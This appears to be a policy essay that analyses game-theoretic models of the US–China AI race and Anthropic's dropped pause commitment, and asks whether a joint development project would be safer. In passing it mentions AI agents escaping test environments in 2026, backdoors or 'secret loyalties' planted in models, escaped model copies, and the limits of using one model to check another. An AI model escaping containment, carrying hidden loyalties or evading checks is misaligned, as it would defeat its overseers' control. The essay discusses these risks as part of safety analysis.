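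Further improvements reduce the overall risk again, because the states are already deploying their most powerful versions and cannot respond by deploying something riskier. Safety research is also more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals would have deployed anyway. So a leader that expects its rival to race regardless has a good reason to share its safety research. It should be more careful about sharing a modest improvement with a rival that is holding back for fear of an accident.

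Stafford and colleagues also question whether a longer lead is always safer. A laggard that badly wants to win may deploy weaker technology at once, despite barely understanding it, if it still has a reasonable chance of winning. If the laggard caught up, it could get the same performance from technology it understood better. A race with a capable laggard can therefore be more dangerous than a tie. The risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that it gives up.

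China is three to nine months behind the United States by public measures, which could put it in a dangerous middle position where it is close enough to win by cutting corners on safety but too far behind to win without doing so. If so, tighter chip controls might increase the danger before reducing it. Stafford and colleagues warn against choosing policies just to adjust the size of a gap, and suggest that it may be better to reduce enmity. In their model, doing so never increases the risk.

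### Knowing how strong the rival is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They call a race more "decisive" when a small lead in score gives a state a larger chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 0, both states are equally likely to win, whatever their scores. At 10, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 73% of the time. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skipping a precaution increases a state's chance of winning by more.

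Learning a rival's strength can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but cut their precautions drastically if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of strength is safer than private knowledge if decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6. They expect decisiveness to be high in the final stages of a race, when developers know what they must do to succeed.

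This complicates the case for inspections. Two states that agree to inspect each other's laboratories will learn how close they are. That should calm a race early on, but if the agreement collapsed near the end, the states would resume racing with the knowledge that makes a close race most dangerous.

Secrecy can also cause a race that openness would have prevented. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans might not have rushed if they had known this earlier. This example shows that a state may race because it overestimates its rival, but it isn't evidence that the Americans made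 their missiles less safe.

Their paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states' tests are equally dangerous, enmity is at its highest and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each can end up choosing half as much safety as before, because its own care now prevents only half of the danger. This version may be closer to actual AI development, where agents escaped from test environments in 2026 before their developers had released them.

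Emery-Xu and colleagues also vary how harmful a disaster would be, and find that states take at least as much care when the harm is greater. But a state that fears disaster will still take less care when racing a reckless rival than when racing a cautious one.

### What competition has done to safety commitments

The clearest recent evidence comes from Anthropic. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks, the company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

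Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). According to Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

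The change also affected security. Anthropic had committed to a future standard that would stop even hostile governments from stealing its models, but that standard is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Competition between companies may therefore weaken the leading state's position as well as its safety.

It is less clear that competition has changed what Anthropic does. Williams and Freund point out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard, and that it now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They add that the old rules discouraged it from admitting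 that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

A company also has an interest in blaming its competitors for a decision that helps it commercially. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks *The Wall Street Journal* oversimplified but was not wrong when it attributed the change to competitive pressure. He reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. The episode is therefore good evidence that competition makes a costly promise hard to keep, but weaker evidence that competition has shortened testing.

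Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor with a model that capable can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In a close race with a careless competitor, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

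These promises resemble the preferences of a player in a trust game who will hold back if the others do. They also resemble the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who gives up some of its lead for safety and can't do so once the lead is gone. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similarly suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. But a company gives up very little by supporting a slowdown that it doesn't expect to happen.

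### Competing to be safer

Competition can also make companies more careful. Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top" by showing that a developer could be careful and still succeed commercially. There is some evidence that this worked. Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, in 2023, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. According to Williams and Freund, these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

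Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own, if matching it costs no more than it cost the competitor, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so. This sort of competition should spread good ideas that are easy to copy, but it offers much less protection if safety requires months of waiting.

Customers may provide a stronger incentive. Tabarrok argues that they want AI that does what they ask, and Parrack's account of OpenAI's delays suggests that carelessness can slow a developer down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that as AI makes work cheap to produce, confidence that the work is right becomes scarce and valuable. A company that can check its systems' work and accept responsibility for failures therefore has an advantage that competitors will find hard to copy.

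But the same paper argues that competition can push companies to release systems that nobody has properly checked. Users could judge the results of the first popular chatbots and image generators in seconds, but agents now take on longer tasks that are much harder to check. When checking is expensive, a company can profit by skipping it, because the company keeps the gains while others bear much of the hidden risk.

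The market rewards the kinds of safety that customers can see. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will probably find another supplier. Customers can't see that a developer has reduced the chance of losing control of its next model from 2% to 1%, and most of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers. Some research improves both kinds of safety, since a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful and perhaps less dangerous. But we shouldn't expect commercial competition to protect people from rare catastrophes as well as it protects customers from everyday failures. Even Anthropic, which set out to make safety a commercial advantage, gave up its promise to pause.

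### Rivalry between companies and between states

Most of this evidence concerns competition between companies. In its policy, Anthropic justifies dropping the pause by citing what other AI developers might do, without singling out Chinese ones. Karpf describes the race as a contest for market share and investors' money. An agreement between the United States and China would not end that contest unless it also bound the American companies.

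In the model with public capabilities, a leader's safety depends only on its nearest competitor. Suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of the next American company and 0.4 ahead of the best Chinese company, with enmity at its maximum throughout.

| Arrangement | Nearest outside competitor | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company races | American | 0.1 | 90% |
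| The leader merges with the best Chinese company only | American | 0.1 | 90% |
| All American companies act as one | Chinese | 0.4 | 60% |
| All American and Chinese companies merge | None | 1 | 0% |

In this example, merging one American company with one Chinese company improves safety only if it strengthens the leader. Coordination among American companies removes a third of the risk without giving China anything. Pooling with China removes the rest only if every other company joins or stops.

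The example probably exaggerates the pressure between American companies, since few of them would regard a domestic competitor's safe success as a disaster. If the enmity between them were only 0.25, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.4 even with a domestic competitor just 0.1 behind. Coordinating the American companies would then not improve safety, and China would be the main obstacle to improving it. So the value of pooling depends on whether the leading developer worries more about a commercial competitor close behind it or a foreign one further back.

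The two kinds of rivalry are also connected, because a government that fears losing to a foreign rival is less likely to regulate its own companies. Rivalry with China can therefore increase corner-cutting in American companies even if their engineers never think about China. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. They add that countries find it much harder to stop a race to the bottom between themselves than one within their borders, since no authority can impose rules on all of them.

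Fears of a race may be exaggerated. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of that story. Much of the lobbying has come from technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding regulation. If the threat from China is partly an excuse, Congress could regulate American companies now and lose little. If the threat is real, domestic regulation would still let those companies use the American lead to work on safety, but only until that lead ran out. Pooling development would then be worth considering to address the danger that remained.

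## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains a race

If a misalignment catastrophe would hurt both states, fear of it might slow them down even if they do not pool development. That depends on whether holding back makes a state any safer, and Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's differ on this point. These two models and two others show when, if ever, a larger danger restrains a race.

### If the rival holds back

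*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, presents the simplest model. Two equal countries each choose once between a normal pace of development and a faster one with less spending on reducing risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first, and if both choose the same pace, each has an even chance. If either accelerates, both suffer a fixed loss, *c*, when AGI arrives. This loss covers misalignment and other dangers, such as misuse and war.

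Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of coming first. The table lists country A's expected payoff first, then country B's.

| | B keeps the normal pace | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the normal pace | 60, 60 | 44 − *c*, 76 − *c* |
| A accelerates | 76 − *c*, 44 − *c* | 60 − *c*, 60 − *c* |

If B keeps the normal pace, A gains 16 and loses *c* by accelerating. When *c* is below 16, both countries accelerate and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is above 16, each country does better at the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it, so the game is a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

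To restrain a country, the harm from catastrophe therefore only has to exceed the first-mover advantage multiplied by the extra chance of winning that the country gets from accelerating alone. In this example, the advantage is 80 and the extra chance is 20 percentage points, so the harm has to exceed 16 rather than the full 80. If cutting corners improves a country's odds less, a smaller danger is enough to restrain it.

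*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a complete halt instead of a slower race. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get a payoff of 0. If one side builds alone, it certainly wins, but its AI may be misaligned. Building alone is worse than halting if the probability of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from catastrophe. This threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The value of losing to the rival does not affect the threshold, because a rival that has stopped cannot win.

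Restraint also depends on what countries earn before AGI arrives. In another version of the RAND model, each country picks a pace and keeps it until AGI arrives, earning some return from ordinary AI in every period. Suppose *c* is 30, so that a country that accelerates alone loses 14 on balance if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each period, a country will still accelerate alone if doing so earns it at least 1.6 more per period. If the chance is only 1%, an extra 0.14 is enough. When AGI seems far away, present profits may therefore outweigh a danger that would restrain both countries if AGI were imminent.

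*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, extends a similar analysis to risks that accumulate over time and finds that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

### If the rival races

In the RAND table, however, the shared catastrophe gives A no reason to hold back if B accelerates. A gets 60 − *c* if it also accelerates and 44 − *c* if it does not, so it gains 16 by accelerating. The cost *c* is the same either way because B's acceleration alone exposes both countries to all of it. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium however bad the catastrophe would be.

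The loss also cancels out in Tan's model, where each state compares these two payoffs:

Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Following: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is aligned, D is each state's loss if it is misaligned, I is the cost of building it, and S is the follower's share of the benefits. The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so a state prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], regardless of D.

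Suppose AGI costs 10 to build and is worth 50, all of which goes to the state that deploys it. It has a 10% chance of being misaligned, in which case each state would lose 1,000. A state that deploys AGI can expect 45 − 100 − 10 = −65. If its rival deploys instead, it can expect −100. It therefore deploys, although it expects a loss. If misalignment would lose each state 2,000, the two figures would be −165 and −200, and the state would still deploy.

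In this example, states want to go first once AGI is worth more than about 11, but deploying it is a net loss until it is worth about 122. The range between those values is Tan's "suicide region". Doubling the harm from catastrophe doesn't change the lower limit but raises the upper one to about 233.

Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't strike first can usually expect to survive. If holding back from AGI were worth 0 instead of −100, a state in the example would wait until AGI was worth 122, and a worse catastrophe would make it wait longer. Tan also expects accidents to do little to slow the race, because even if an accident convinced both states that misalignment would be worse than they had thought, D would rise on both sides of the comparison. An accident would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing to share the benefits.

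The cancellation is exact only if the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. In Tan's model, safety research reduces the chance of misalignment by a constant proportion in each period. If two years of research have brought it down to 10%, another six months would bring it down to 5.6%. Suppose AGI is worth 100 and the rival would deploy six months later if the leader stood aside. The leader would then do better to stand aside if the loss from a catastrophe exceeded about 1,830, or 18 times the value of AGI. A government thinking about national advantage would be very unlikely to put the loss that high, but one that takes human extinction seriously could easily do so.

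Restraint also matters more if the loser's AI can cause a disaster. Mutual restraint can then become the only equilibrium, as the LessWrong poster notes in the comments. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing 20, the rival is racing, and each side's system has a separate 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a state joins the race, the total risk rises from 10% to 19%. Joining is worth 0.81 × 60 − 0.19 × D, while staying out is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × D. The state should stay out if the harm from a catastrophe, D, exceeds 340, or 3.4 times the value of winning.

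This case may be closer to the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents did damage even though their developer had not won any race. Tan's assumption fits better if the first superintelligence would quickly prevent anyone else from building another. A government therefore needs to judge how a catastrophe would happen before it can tell whether its own restraint would protect it.

### When the winner's caution sets the risk

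In Roussel and colleagues' game about a moratorium, a state can reduce the danger by pausing even if its rival races. Its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

Here *s* is the state's own safety level and *r* is its rival's. The level is 1 if a state pauses, which makes its system completely safe, and 0.85 if it races. C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

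Racing improves a state's odds against a paused rival, and uncertainty about the technology, σ, determines by how much. With σ at 0.2, racing multiplies the odds by about 2.1. Two equal states then face these chances:

| Choices | First state's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| Only the first state races | 68% | 10% |
| Only the second state races | 32% | 10% |
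| Both race | 50% | 15% |

When W is 1, a state whose rival pauses can expect 0.5 from pausing and 0.577 − 0.102C from racing, so it should pause if C is above about 0.76. If the rival races, the state can expect 0.321 − 0.102C from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C from racing. It should then pause only if C is above about 2.16, meaning a catastrophe is more than twice as bad as a safe win is good.

The general formulas show what moves these thresholds. Let *q* be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, with *s* at its racing level of 0.85. In the example, B is 0.75. The state should pause against a paused rival if C is at least

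[W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × q − 1,

and against a racing rival if C is at least

[sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Both thresholds fall if the winner's advantage is smaller or the state is more likely to win anyway.

The threshold of 2.16 exists only because a paused state can still win. Its 32% chance of finishing first with a safe system lowers the overall risk from 15% to 10%. If pausing took a state out of the race completely, its rival would certainly win, the risk would be 15% whether or not it paused, and the loss would cancel as it does for Tan. It is plausible that a state could pause for a few months of testing and keep a one-in-three chance of winning, but much less plausible that it could do so after stopping for years.

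Roussel and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four "worlds". Three apply when the states are equal. In Preemption, the cost is below 0.76 and both states race. In Trust, the cost is between 0.76 and 2.16 and each state will pause if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, the cost is above 2.16 and both pause. In the fourth world, Subversion, one state is well ahead and pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it.

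Subversion matters most for the United States. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both states made the same choice, with the other numbers unchanged. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and would prefer to win safely. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 35% by racing against a paused leader, and it does so unless the loss from a catastrophe is more than about 1.8. With a loss of 1, therefore, only the leader pauses, even though both states take the danger equally seriously. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.60, compared with 0.80 if both paused.

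### If safety research can catch up

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race in which danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. A racing firm advances at speed 1, and safety research advances at a slower speed, *g*. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's technology advances.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would lower the value of racing as much as the actual, changing danger does. Pacing becomes an equilibrium once this hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being an equilibrium once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

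The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get from racing together instead of keeping pace with safety research. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms are better off racing despite the danger. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even though its rival uses the time to catch up.

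In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, the firms may either both pace or both race. If they start level with each other and with safety research, each firm gets 0.4 per unit of its initial profits when both pace and 0.345 when both race. But a leader whose rival will race whatever happens gets slightly less by waiting for the rival to catch up (0.340) than by racing at once (0.345). Both firms would therefore prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

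The table compares what happens in the four models if one state holds back and the other races:

| Model | Effect on the danger | Can a large danger rule out mutual racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | None | No |
| Tan | None | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Falls from 15% to 10% between equal states | Yes, above a cost of 2.16 |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Disappears while the leader keeps pace with safety research | Yes, above the upper cutoff |

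The model that best fits the United States and China may change over time. While American systems are the most advanced and the most dangerous, slowing them down reduces the danger to both countries. Once China catches up, further American restraint does little unless China slows down too. Fear of catastrophe may therefore be enough to make the leading country slow down for safety while it is ahead, but not enough to make it fall behind.

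Fudenberg and Koh's model also suggests that the effect of safety research on racing depends on the kind of research. When safety research moves faster, states give up less by keeping pace with it, which favours restraint. If *g* rose to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 would rule out racing. But research that only makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety lowers the hazard, which favours racing. This is consistent with Stafford and colleagues' finding that a modest safety improvement can tempt states into a race.

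In the model, firms also keep racing once the most advanced systems are far beyond what safety research can handle. Waiting for the research to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth with the danger still present.

Because the model describes companies, its players lose only future profits in a disaster. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would accept restraint at a lower hazard. But states care more about relative power than companies do, which would bring β closer to α. If β were 1.8 in the example, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and the upper one would stay at 1. Two bitter rivals would gain little from racing together, but each would still lose as much by slowing down alone, so restraint would depend on trust over a much wider range of hazards.

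### Hidden progress

A developer can respond to a rival's cheating only after noticing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm builds a model internally and when the model becomes public and starts to earn money or cause danger. A firm that secretly speeds up during the lag builds a lead that its rival cannot undo by racing afterwards.

With the same values for α, β and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formulas give the longest lag at which both firms will keep pacing. The lags are in the model's own time units, which do not correspond to months.

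| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Pacing survives at any lag |

An agreement can therefore withstand more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, since a firm that cheats may not survive to benefit from its lead. Secrecy is still harmful when the danger is high, because with any lag, both firms racing is also a possible equilibrium, though Fudenberg and Koh use a looser definition of equilibrium for this part of the model. To shorten the lag, they suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, inside the companies. This was also the first step in Amodei's plan.

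Developers must also believe that their rivals can stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. If they find out too slowly, in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

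The same happens whenever detection is not instant and each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Better monitoring can then make things worse before it makes them better, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Tan adds that inspections might show a laggard that it is about to lose, which could provoke it to deploy an unsafe system at once.

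### What pooling would change

All four models compare racing with restraint, and none includes a joint laboratory. But pooling would change several of the quantities that determine their results, including the winner's advantage. In the RAND example, if each country got 60 no matter which finished first, even a small loss from catastrophe would make accelerating the worse choice.

Roussel and colleagues' thresholds for two equal states fall in the same way:

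| Winner's advantage (W) | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | Any | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | Any | Any |

A partial share could be enough to end Subversion. When the leader has an 80% chance of winning and the loss from a catastrophe is set at 1, the laggard stops racing against a paused leader if losing safely is worth at least 29% of a safe win. The leader might be able to offer that much without merging laboratories. However, in the model, the loser can gain without the winner losing anything. That is realistic for new medicines, which both countries can use, but not for military power.

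In Tan's model, the follower's share comes out of the winner's benefits. Tan shows that an equal split ends the suicide region, because nobody gains by going first. A joint project that also split the costs would go further, because each partner would get half the benefits and pay half the costs but still suffer the whole of its own loss in a catastrophe. With the earlier numbers, the partners would deploy only if AGI was worth at least 233, compared with 11 in a race. Someone acting for both states would use the same threshold. If the model were easy to copy, so that both partners could enjoy the full benefits, the threshold would fall to about 117.

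Tan also proposes having states post a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. A deposit equal to a state's own loss from a catastrophe would stop it from deploying at an expected loss, and twice that amount would make it count its rival's loss as well. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still encourage some delay. It is also unclear who could collect the deposit from the United States or China. A shared prize avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to punish a great power.

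Pooling would remove the lag in seeing a rival's internal models, at least for joint work, though the lag would remain for any secret national project. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, proposes a consortium whose members share trained weights continuously and lose access within 72 hours if they break the rules. Expulsion would be a real penalty while the shared models were improving quickly, but a weak one late in the race, when a member could leave with a copy of a nearly finished system.

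Even a perfectly unified project would not always choose restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms do better by racing together than by pacing if the hazard is below the lower of two cutoffs, so partners with the same payoffs would choose to go fast. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is already an equilibrium and racing is not. Pooling would therefore help most between the cutoffs, where it could replace a race that leaves both sides worse off than pacing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. They also find that mergers can improve welfare in some circumstances. Merging two of many competitors might still leave the number above the critical level.

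For a leader with a large advantage, a danger great enough to make pooling attractive may already be great enough to sustain mutual limits. Suppose the leader in the RAND example instead wins 80% of the time when both countries choose the same pace. It can expect 84 − *c* from a race and 60 from an equal joint project, so it prefers pooling to racing only if *c* is above 24. Suppose also that cheating on a mutual slowdown would raise the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 35%, a gain worth 12 to the rival, and that the leader would gain less by cheating. Both countries will then keep to the slowdown if *c* is above 12. The leader can expect 84 under the slowdown, so it has no reason to accept 60 from a joint project.

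The case for pooling is stronger when the lead is small. With a 55% chance of winning, the leader can expect 64 − *c* from a race and prefers an equal joint project once *c* is above 4. If cheating is still worth 12 to the rival, a slowdown is unstable until *c* reaches 12, because the danger is too small to deter the rival from cheating. When *c* is between 4 and 12, the leader therefore prefers pooling to racing, and a slowdown would not hold.

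If a cap locked the rival into second place, complying would be worth 20 to the rival and cheating would be worth 48 − *c*, so it would cheat unless *c* was above 28. Even the leader with an 80% chance of winning might then need to pool when *c* was between 24 and 28, unless it offered the rival better terms.

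## Whether a joint project would be safer

The earlier examples assumed that pooling would halve the risk of a catastrophe. A joint project might reduce the risk further, because it would have no close rival to outrun and could draw on both countries' safety researchers. But it might be more dangerous than a race if two governments that distrust each other could not act together in an emergency.

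### With no rival to outrun

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time, but a company that slows down alone is less likely to win the commercial prize.

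| Arrangement | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One rule for all, delaying them by a year at most | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

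The figures for three racing companies come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, so the differences between the rows matter more than the levels. A joint project that included every developer could behave like companies under a single rule, in which case the risk would fall from 75% to 6%. If the merger only reduced three competitors to two, the risk would fall to 53%.

To reach the 6% risk, companies under that rule cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power and take almost six years to do what they would finish in a year and a half if they raced. If the partners accepted a delay of at most a year, the risk would be 47%. Slowing down also helps only if researchers use the time to learn how to make AI safer. Otherwise, the companies in Gan's model would have no reason to slow down, even under a common rule.

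In the model, the rule works equally well whether the companies merge or stay separate. The calculation therefore supports mutual limits as much as pooling, unless a merger makes the rule easier to keep.

### Shared research and mutual scrutiny

A joint project could also produce more safety research, which tends to be underfunded because everyone benefits from it, whoever pays. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international project for safety research alone, which would attract new people to the field by offering them exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models. A joint laboratory could offer the same resources, and its safety researchers could study the newest model while colleagues were still building it.

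Rivals with separate projects have a reason to withhold some safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that some safety techniques also make models more capable. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A country in the lead that shares such a technique may help its rival catch up. A joint project would remove that reason for secrecy if both countries got the resulting model.

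American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety, so combining them in one project would add less than it otherwise would. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. A joint project would mainly give researchers access to work that companies do not publish.

Each side could also watch the other. A Chinese engineer in a joint laboratory would have good reason to look for a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency in a model to serve a particular person or government, but would also have a chance to insert one. Bucknall and colleagues list such backdoors among the risks of working with a rival, even when the work is limited to safety.

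Mutual scrutiny should work better against misalignment, because neither government wants a model that obeys nobody. Both would want to find any misalignment, although the team responsible might still try to hide it to avoid blame or delay.

### Deciding when to stop

A joint project could stop both countries' work with one decision, but somebody has to be able to make it quickly.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes safeguards for a project run by the US government. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of each new model. The project would also need a fast way to report danger. The American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours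 to under one hour in its first year. A joint project would need to alert two governments that quickly, and they would then have to agree on a response.

A joint project would be safer if either government could stop the work and both had to agree to restart it, because a deadlock would then leave the project paused. If stopping required both governments' agreement, one could keep a dangerous system running over the other's objection. But a government could abuse the power to stop work by raising false safety concerns to keep the joint laboratory idle while its own secret project caught up. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) warns that countries with so little trust may be tempted to "weaponize safety standards".

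A veto is also dangerous when an emergency requires action as well as a pause. If copies of a model escaped, the partners might have to shut down networks and search computers in both countries, but each government would be reluctant to give the other access to its systems.

Joint projects can be slow even without an emergency. ITER, a fusion experiment that several rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private companies are on track to overtake it. A similar delay could let others overtake the joint laboratory, which is supposed to reassure both governments by staying ahead of every other project. If nobody else were building superintelligence, the delay would be harmless or even welcome.

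Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) tries to avoid this problem in the allied project by giving the partners a say in only a few decisions, an arrangement that would not suit a project of equals.

### Theft and shared flaws

A thief who copied the joint project's model could develop it further without the project's precautions. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether merging Western developers would make theft harder. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on security. However, a very large one might have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate and might provoke more serious attacks.

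If China were a partner, it would no longer need to steal the model. But the project would have insiders who answered to two governments, and a third country could attack through whichever partner had the weaker security. The two security services would probably also hesitate to show each other how they catch spies. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on general standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own measures secret. Keeping those measures secret would be much harder if the rivals guarded the same model.

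A joint project would also carry the danger of making everyone depend on one design, with no independently built system to reveal its flaws. Separate projects offer only limited protection against this, because their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. One likely reason is that companies train their models on much of the same internet text.

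Using one model to check another therefore has limits. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among five programs written by different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Models acting as judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. More accurate models share more of their errors, even when different companies built them, so these checks may become less effective as AI improves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how varied a group of models is.

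A merger would still lose some variety, because models from the same company share even more errors than models from different companies. It is unclear how far these results apply to misalignment, since the experiments measured wrong answers, not hidden goals. A joint project could keep some variety by giving separate teams different approaches to safety, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for a government project.

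### Racing inside and outside the project

Partners in a joint project might still race each other. If each country had its own version of the model, as Goldstein and Salib propose, a country that skipped tests on its version could put it to military or commercial use sooner. Researchers might also save their best ideas for a project at home, which would weaken the joint laboratory and make it more tempting to work on the home project instead.

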